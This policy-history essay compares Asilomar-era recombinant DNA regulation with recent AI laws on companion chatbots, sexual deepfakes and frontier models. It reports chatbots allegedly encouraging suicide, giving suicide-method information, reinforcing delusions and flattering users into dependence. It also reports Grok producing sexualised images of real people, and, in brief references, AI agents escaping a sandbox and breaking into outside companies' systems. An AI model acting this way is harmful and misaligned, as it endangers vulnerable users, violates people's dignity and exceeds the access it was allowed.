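The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), allowed most experiments to resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. It recommended strict standards at first, with changes as knowledge improved. Work with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with toxin genes still had to wait, as did some experiments using more than ten litres of culture.

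### Containment matched to risk

NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned every other type to one of four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes as follows.

| Level | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
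| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

A second set of safeguards, biological containment, was probably the best idea to come out of Asilomar. Researchers would use microbes that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The lowest level, EK1, meant working with K-12, a harmless strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to send NIH data showing that the weakened strain died as intended.

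The two kinds of containment worked together. For example, Berg and colleagues thought DNA from mammals and birds was more likely than frog DNA to contain viruses that infect people, so they wanted researchers who copied random pieces of mammal or bird DNA to use both weakened microbes and a more secure laboratory. The scientists admitted that such rankings were educated guesses.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on the guidelines and on individual proposals, and each university had its own biosafety committee. This resembled the system of institutional review boards, but with a national body above the local ones. Congress had given up such a body for the review boards in the bargain of 1974. The RAC began as 14 scientists and soon added a professor of government and a bioethicist. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such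 as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

### How NIH loosened the rules

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a germ that causes disease. Before relaxing its rules, NIH published a draft, held hearings and mailed a revised proposal to more than 2,500 people, of whom 170 replied. In December 1978 it lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones from the rules.

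The 1978 revision also made later changes easier. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH would publish for comment and the RAC would debate in public before a single official decided. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months until 1982, mostly to relax them, and paid for experiments to measure the risks. According to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995 and some had become high school exercises.

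NIH made the first big revision to its rules after two and a half years, whereas the Common Rule went 26 years without one. One reason is that NIH could decide alone, while fifteen departments and agencies had to agree on changes to the Common Rule. Another is that scientists could test whether a weakened microbe survives in the gut, while people who wanted to reform the review boards had no such evidence. It probably also helped that recombinant DNA had not harmed anyone.

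*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as proof that strict controls need not hold back science, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. But this record is little evidence of whether the controls prevented any harm. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 the overwhelming view was that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. If so, the early restrictions were unnecessary, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1975, and the main achievement was that NIH dropped them once it knew better. Berg, Singer, Fredrickson and Talbot all helped make or run the system, so their favourable accounts call for some caution, but the dates of the revisions are public record.

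### Why early rules were possible

Several conditions made it easier to act early:

- *The field was small.* Berg could gather much of its elite in one chapel, and many of them already knew each other.
- *Most of the money was public.* NIH could make compliance a condition of its grants without asking Congress for a new law.
- *The pause cost little.* It lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and no products yet depended on the technique.
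- *The experts themselves were afraid.* Legislators did not have to overrule the people who understood the subject best.

The third condition was already weakening in 1975. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if the application had become public in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. A few years later, there might have been too much money at stake for a voluntary pause.

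### What the organisers left out

The scientists at Asilomar did not discuss biological weapons. Cobb explains that a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. Susan Wright, a historian quoted in *spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, instead sees the omission as a political choice. She argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support voluntary controls that NIH had already decided to develop.

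The organisers also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer confirm that this was deliberate, because there was little time and the organisers considered such uses too speculative to debate in 1975. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that the rules protected people against little besides escaped microbes.

Private companies were a larger gap in the guidelines' coverage. In July 1976 Senators Kennedy and Javits, who had both taken part in the hearings after Tuskegee, urged President Ford to make sure that all researchers followed the guidelines. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed about the details and no bill reached the floor of either house. Kingdon's theory suggests that the bills failed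 because Congress had a problem and plenty of proposals but no disaster to force a decision.

NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees, and some had asked for approval to make insulin and other products on a large scale. This was better than nothing, but no federal law required companies to take part.

The public had almost no say at first. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for the pause to continue until ordinary people could take part in the decisions, but the participants did not formally discuss it. People outside science gained real power only in local disputes, most famously in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed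 a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business.

None of the Cambridge board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines mandatory. The board is good evidence against the scientists' fear that outsiders would be too ignorant or hostile to judge their work.

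### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

By the 1990s researchers were putting engineered genes into patients, and NIH had extended its guidelines to cover it. The version in the Federal Register (1994) had sections on choosing patients, informed consent, privacy and reporting. In 1997 NIH ended the RAC's power to approve or reject individual trials, which left that decision to the Food and Drug Administration.

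Gelsinger had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, but he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. They were testing whether the treatment was safe and did not expect it to cure anyone in the trial. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, and he died four days later, aged 18.

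Federal investigators found that the team had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving large doses of a similar virus. The director of the institute that ran the trial also held shares in a company with a stake in the research. When NIH asked other teams that used such viruses for their records, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which the teams had reported as the guidelines required.

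The guidelines already required informed consent and reports of harm, so the scandal exposed a failure to obey and enforce them rather than a missing rule. The government suspended the university's gene therapy trials and tightened its monitoring of others. NIH also revised the reporting rules in 2001. According to a notice from NIH (2002), a lead researcher could now delegate reporting only by naming the delegate to NIH in writing. This was a reactive change to a system that had been created in anticipation of harm. The early rules had given officials a framework to repair, but after twenty quiet years officials had perhaps become less careful about checking whether anyone followed it.

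### Asilomar as a model for AI

People worried about AI have often looked to Asilomar for a precedent. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, considers what they could learn from the meeting, including how easy it was for the biologists to delay their research. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, held a conference at the same site in 2017 that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the leading companies did not stop.

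Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that such meetings let the people who build a technology decide which of its risks the public should discuss. J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers Asilomar's main legacy to be its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. The criticism is fair, and the Cambridge hearings suggest a remedy, but wider participation can make agreement harder. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous peoples, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed many subjects and could not agree on a joint statement. Instead they produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. The most detailed dealt with AI in biotechnology and proposed ways to prevent misuse.

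The main objection to the comparison is that the conditions of 1974 no longer hold. AI companies have spent huge sums and compete for customers, so they would lose far more from a pause than a few university laboratories did. When some AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Cobb's lesson from biotechnology is that the time to debate a technology is before it is commercialized, and for AI that time has passed.

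One of the old conditions still partly holds, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models and their leaders could meet in one room. But those companies don't depend on a public agency for their money, so no official can make safety rules a condition of funding, as NIH did in 1976. Their position is closer to that of biotechnology firms in 1977, when Congress tried 16 times to regulate them without passing a law.

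## Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes

The AI cases most like Tuskegee involve teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and people whose photographs were turned into fake sexual images. In both, the press reported on named victims and their families, and legislators then passed laws closely tailored to those harms.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the case, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot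 company. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) credits The New York Times with breaking the story. The suit alleges that Sewell became isolated, that many of the conversations were sexual, and that he spoke openly in them about suicide.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that it became his closest confidant within months, that its replies drew him away from his family, and that it gave him information about suicide methods. When they sued in August 2025, Arshad (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

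OpenAI disputes this account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company expresses sympathy for the family but says the complaint quoted the chats selectively and left out difficult facts about Adam's mental health. In its answer in court, quoted by LexisNexis, OpenAI blamed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It also told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

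Suicide rarely has a single cause. The Garcia case produced no verdict on the chatbot's role in the death because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2026, families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

The general danger was publicly known before Garcia sued. Newspapers had reported in 2023 that a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that some testers had spoken to GPT-4o, the model Adam later used, as if they had formed a bond with it, and recommended further study. But only the companies could see how often such conversations turned to suicide, so on that point outsiders knew less than readers of the medical journals that published the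 Tuskegee results.

### California's SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia's suit. The bill covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla cites the Florida teenager as evidence of the danger. The committee considered the bill on April 8, three days before Adam Raine died, so his death cannot have influenced that version.

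The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the facts alleged and the March 2025 version.

| Duty on the chatbot's operator | Related allegation | In the March 2025 version? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Both teenagers told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Yes, in similar words |
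| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Sewell's isolation and his attachment to a character | Yes, as a reminder to users of all ages that the chatbot is not human |
| Take reasonable measures to keep sexual images from known minors, and not urge them to engage in sexual conduct | Sewell's sexual conversations | No |
| Report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027 | OpenAI's flags on Adam's messages | Yes, but to a different department and with different figures |

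People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law gives outsiders some power to enforce these duties.

The California law fits the facts of Sewell's case much better than the National Research Act fitted those of Tuskegee. California already had a law requiring some bots to identify themselves and another against addictive social media feeds, and both probably gave the drafters ideas, but it had no equivalent of the review committees that Congress adopted in 1974. Sewell's case therefore seems to have shaped the law's content as well as its timing.

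A law can be based on the facts of a case and still do little to prevent a similar one. The New York Times reported that Sewell knew he was talking to software, and that a notice above his chats described everything the characters said as made up. He would have learned nothing new from another reminder every three hours. Referrals to crisis services have a similar weakness, since even the Raines acknowledge in their complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam such information. The limit on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement to have sex, but it may not cover the sexual text role-play that Garcia describes in her suit.

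The duty to prevent suicide content could do more, because it covers the chatbot's replies as well as the accompanying notices. But each operator writes its own protocol, and no official has to approve it.

### The amendments of September 2025

The Raines sued on August 26, 2025, and their story received wide coverage. Nine days later, legislators weakened SB 243. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the amendments replaced independent audits with reports by the companies, limited the three-hour reminders to users the company knows are minors, and exempted smart speakers and some video games. The final law also lacked the March version's ban on unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more.

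The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support, arguing that companies could easily avoid knowing their users' ages and that the bill would give parents a false sense of protection. Trade associations still opposed the bill, partly because they thought the definition covered general-purpose models and feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a reminder that failed to appear on time.

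LegiScan's *CA SB243* records that the Assembly passed the weaker bill by 59 votes to 1 on September 10, and the Senate agreed by 33 to 3 the next day. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 28 to 5, before Adam Raine's case became public. His case may have made it harder to vote no, but it did not keep the audits in the bill. Public anger seems to have pressured legislators to pass something without ending the companies' influence over the details.

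On October 13, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought the bill might amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

New York had acted first, when its legislature put a companion chatbot law into the state budget in May 2025. The law took effect that November. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and, unlike California's law, reminders for adults as well as children. The state attorney general enforces it.

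### Hearings and company promises

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots. Five days later, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee. California's legislature had already voted, so their testimony could have affected SB 243 only through the governor. In October, two of the senators who had heard the testimony, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages.

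The companies made changes that went further than California's law. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced parental controls that can alert parents to signs of distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised that it would also let adults name a trusted contact.

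The Raines had asked the court for much of this and more, including age checks, parental consent, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. SB 243 requires none of these five measures, though OpenAI has voluntarily adopted something like the alerts. The audits matter particularly because they would let outsiders check whether the other safeguards work.

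### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. Beyond suicide, the claims covered data collection from minors, behavioural addiction and cognitive harm (WUSF, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

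On October 14, 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. Their examples include replies that encourage suicide, violence and delusions, give dangerous medical advice, or are designed to please users and make them dependent. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of their claims don't involve conversations, such as the claim that OpenAI's software agents broke into another company's systems.

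The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Like the thalidomide disaster in 1962, the deaths of teenagers have given officials a chance to seek control over a much wider set of risks.

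OpenAI, which had introduced a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August, replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. That would serve OpenAI's interests, but the point is sound. The states could sue under general consumer protection laws without a new statute, but a court order or settlement would bind only OpenAI. Meta's settlement that August over teenagers and social media, which Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts at $18 billion, likewise imposed no duties on its competitors.

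Concern about chatbots crosses party lines. All seven sponsors of SB 243 were Democrats, and seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans.

### Adults and ordinary assistants

Delusion and dependence among adult chatbot users have led to many lawsuits but few specific rules. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. SB 243's suicide protocol could help someone in his position, but the law doesn't address replies that confirm a delusion.

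Legislators knew that adults were at risk. Their analysis of SB 243 describes the Belgian man, a father in his thirties who came to believe the chatbot was a real person. The March version of the bill would have reminded him every three hours, but late amendments removed that protection for adults. Under the final text, an adult like him would receive a notice only if a "reasonable person" would be misled, and someone losing touch with reality may be misled when a reasonable person would not be.

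The number of adults affected may be large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million users, that would be more than half a million people a week. ChatGPT may not have caused their symptoms, since many people with mental illness use popular products. But if chatbots make even a small share of these users worse, they could do more total harm than the cases that led to the laws. Like the fumes in the ferry example, this harm would build up mostly unnoticed.

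It is also uncertain whether the laws cover general assistants. The legislature's analysis contrasts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with apps that companies market as companions, which suggests that legislators mainly had companion apps in mind. But the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker advertises it, and it exempts only bots with narrow uses such as customer service, so it probably includes ChatGPT. If it did not, the law would not apply to the product at the centre of the Raine case.

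Even so, a law on companion chatbots can't cover everything an assistant does. SB 243, for example, has no provision on medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

There is little evidence so far on whether the rules work. A RAND Corporation study, reported by Fortune (2025) on the day the Raines sued, found that leading chatbots avoided the most dangerous questions about suicide but answered less extreme ones inconsistently. The study predates the laws, so it is useful only as a baseline. In October 2026 the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did.

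From July 2027 California will require companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but these figures will not show whether the referrals helped. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it. The March version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, which would have been a better measure of the product's behaviour.

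### School deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

The second group of cases involves sexual deepfakes, which were publicly known almost from the start. In 2017 a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and the username, "deepfakes", became the term for such videos. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent of them as non-consensual pornography. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes that same year, but Congress did not act.

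As the software became easier to use, schoolchildren started making such images of one another. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into fake nudes and shared them. The same month, girls at a high school in New Jersey learned that boys had passed around fake nude images of them. In January 2024 X removed fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift within about a day, after they had drawn tens of millions of views. Elliston's images stayed on Snapchat for months, her mother said, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company.

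Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the session of Congress ended before the House voted. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The Act does two main things:

- It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, whether they are genuine or made with AI, or to threaten to do so.
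- It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect a year after the signing.

The 48-hour limit directly addresses Elliston's experience, because her family's main problem was that nobody would remove the images. Parts of the Act had precedents. Members of Congress had proposed bills against sharing genuine intimate images since at least 2017, and in 2022 Congress gave victims of such sharing a right to sue. The school cases and the Swift images led Congress to cover fakes as well, and helped the Act pass.

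Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Act has no penalty for false removal requests, so people could use it to remove lawful material. Platforms have little reason to resist, since the Act protects them if they remove too much in good faith. The Act also applies to publishing images rather than making them, so a pupil who creates a fake and keeps it doesn't violate the Act, and neither does the company that sells the software.

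### Grok in January 2026

The second weakness became obvious within months. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. In late December 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or even less clothing, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

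In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge tested a new Grok video feature and received topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Few officials reacted to this warning until ordinary women found altered pictures of themselves under their own posts.

X limited image generation to paying users on January 9, 2026, and five days later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile blocked Grok, and they restored access only after X promised safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms that was already in force.

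Most of the legal measures that followed were also older than the episode.

| Measure | Before January 2026 | After the episode |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating intimate images without consent, or asking for them | Parliament had passed it in June 2025, but it was not in force | In force from February 2026 |
| UK ban on tools designed to make fake nudes | The government had announced it in December 2025 | Ministers promised to add it to a bill already before Parliament |
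| US right to sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes (the DEFIANCE Act) | The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024 | The Senate passed it again in January 2026 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make fake nudes | Not among the practices banned by the EU's AI Act | The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to add it |

In the United Kingdom, the outcry mainly affected when the law took effect. Parliament had decided seven months earlier that creating these images should be a crime, but the government brought the offence into force only after thousands of women had become victims. Acting sooner might have deterred some users, although the law would still have been hard to enforce because users were often anonymous. The episode had more influence on the European ban, which legislators had left out of the original Act.

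In January, X had no US federal obligation to remove Grok's images within 48 hours, because the platforms' removal duty did not begin until May 2026. Even after that date, many of the images would fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct, because Grok's users mostly asked for images of people in bikinis and underwear. The drafters had worked from cases of fake nudes. The British offence is wider because its definition of an intimate image includes people in their underwear.

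Britain's Online Safety Act also had a gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Act on January 12, but found that the Act did not let it investigate images people created in Grok's separate app. Parliament had written the Act in 2023 mainly for services where users share material with each other or search for it, so it did not always cover chatbots that generate the material themselves. In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

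X's own restrictions were only partly effective. Reuters reporters tested Grok again after the January changes and found it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented.

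## European and state AI laws passed without a disaster

The European Union's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are the strongest evidence against the view that AI oversight is only reactive. Legislators passed them before any AI model had caused a catastrophe. Unlike the laws on companion chatbots and fake nudes, they mostly did not follow cases with victims whom legislators could name.

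### The AI Act's levels of risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. Makers of high-risk AI, used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing or public benefits, would have to meet safety requirements before selling it. Chatbot makers would only have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and most other software would face no new rules.

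The maker of a high-risk system has to identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate how likely they are, including when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. This is anticipatory regulation, because the maker must assess the dangers before anyone is hurt.

Regulators were sorting activities by risk before they applied the method to AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, writes that the approach became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when officials thought that too much regulation was holding industry back. Fry also suggests that the mad cow disease scandal may explain why the EU took the same approach to meat. A rule written before any AI disaster may therefore follow a model developed in response to an older scandal in another field.

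Fry objects that the method assumes regulators can estimate the probability and size of a harm, which nobody can do for some kinds of AI. This is a serious problem for general-purpose models, which had no clear category in the Commission's proposal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

One scandal did influence the Act. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had made only small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, but had to repay everything they had received, and some parents lost their homes.

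From 2013 the authority used a self-learning algorithm to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications but had no explanation of why the software had picked them. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

In 2017, before the public knew, one of the authority's own lawyers warned in a memo that it had treated parents unlawfully. The national ombudsman criticised its conduct the same year. Journalists then pursued the story, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

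The Commission published its proposal three months later, but the affair can't have produced the basic design, because a February 2020 white paper had already proposed strict rules for high-risk uses of AI and few for the rest. The affair had more influence on the later negotiations, when members of the European Parliament cited it in calling for stronger limits on how public authorities use AI. The final Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, a duty that wasn't in the Commission's proposal.

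This duty fits the facts of the Dutch case fairly closely. An authority must state which groups the system is likely to affect, what could harm them, how people will supervise the software and how those affected can complain. A tax office that answered these questions honestly would have had to consider how its use of nationality would affect immigrant families.

But the algorithm only selected the families. Officials and judges then applied a rule that made parents repay the full benefit over a minor error, and the AI Act does not deal with harsh benefit rules. The Act also would not apply if a tax office chose the same families by hand, out of the same prejudice.

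### The chapter added after ChatGPT

EU governments had discussed general-purpose AI since late 2021. The text they agreed on December 6, 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, already covered general-purpose AI but left the details to later legislation. ChatGPT's popularity made that approach look inadequate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, but the negotiators settled on binding rules in December 2023, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

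Legislators greatly expanded provisions already in the draft Act in response to ChatGPT, which was a demonstrated capability rather than a scandal. This part of the Act is therefore partly reactive and partly anticipatory.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

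The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control among the risks. Legislators named all three in the AI Act's preamble in 2024, two years before AI agents broke into outside companies during tests.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties were meant to start in stages, but in 2026 the EU postponed the largest group with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is dated July 8 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before many of the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

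| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | Apply since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on sale before August 2026 | Apply since December 2, 2026 |
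| New bans on AI for making fake nudes of real people or child abuse images | Apply since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as benefits, hiring and policing | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave the EU more time.

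The same amending law shows that scandals can alter an anticipatory statute without always bringing its duties into force quickly. It added the ban on fake nudes that the European Parliament had backed after the Grok episode, and the ban took effect within five months. But the assessment of fundamental rights, the duty closest to the Dutch affair, will not apply until December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), nearly seven years after the Dutch government resigned.

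### SB 1047 and the dispute over evidence

California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, SB 1047, failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, pay for yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an event such as an attack on infrastructure.

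The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom argued in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of where people used a model.

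Newsom's objection that the bill covered only very large models cannot have been decisive, because a year later he signed one that does too. The disagreement about evidence seems more important. Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. In the month of the veto, he also signed several bills against sexual deepfakes, which already had many victims.

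The bill's opponents reasonably worried that nobody could show which safeguards would prevent a catastrophe that had never happened, while developers, especially those who give their models away, would face costs immediately. Supporters replied that conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk might not arrive until the catastrophe happened. They could add that companies hold much of the earlier evidence, so a government that waits for it before legislating may never see it.

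After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the June 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report harmful incidents to the government. These measures produce evidence and most cost little, so legislators can justify them with less proof than a ban on releasing a model would need. The report thus gave legislators measures they could adopt without first settling the dispute over how dangerous the models are.

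### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto and two weeks before signing the law on companion chatbots. No disaster had happened since the veto. The second bill was much milder than the first, Anthropic had endorsed it, and the governor's own experts had done preparatory work for it. Kingdon's policy window can evidently open without a crisis if the proposal demands little enough.

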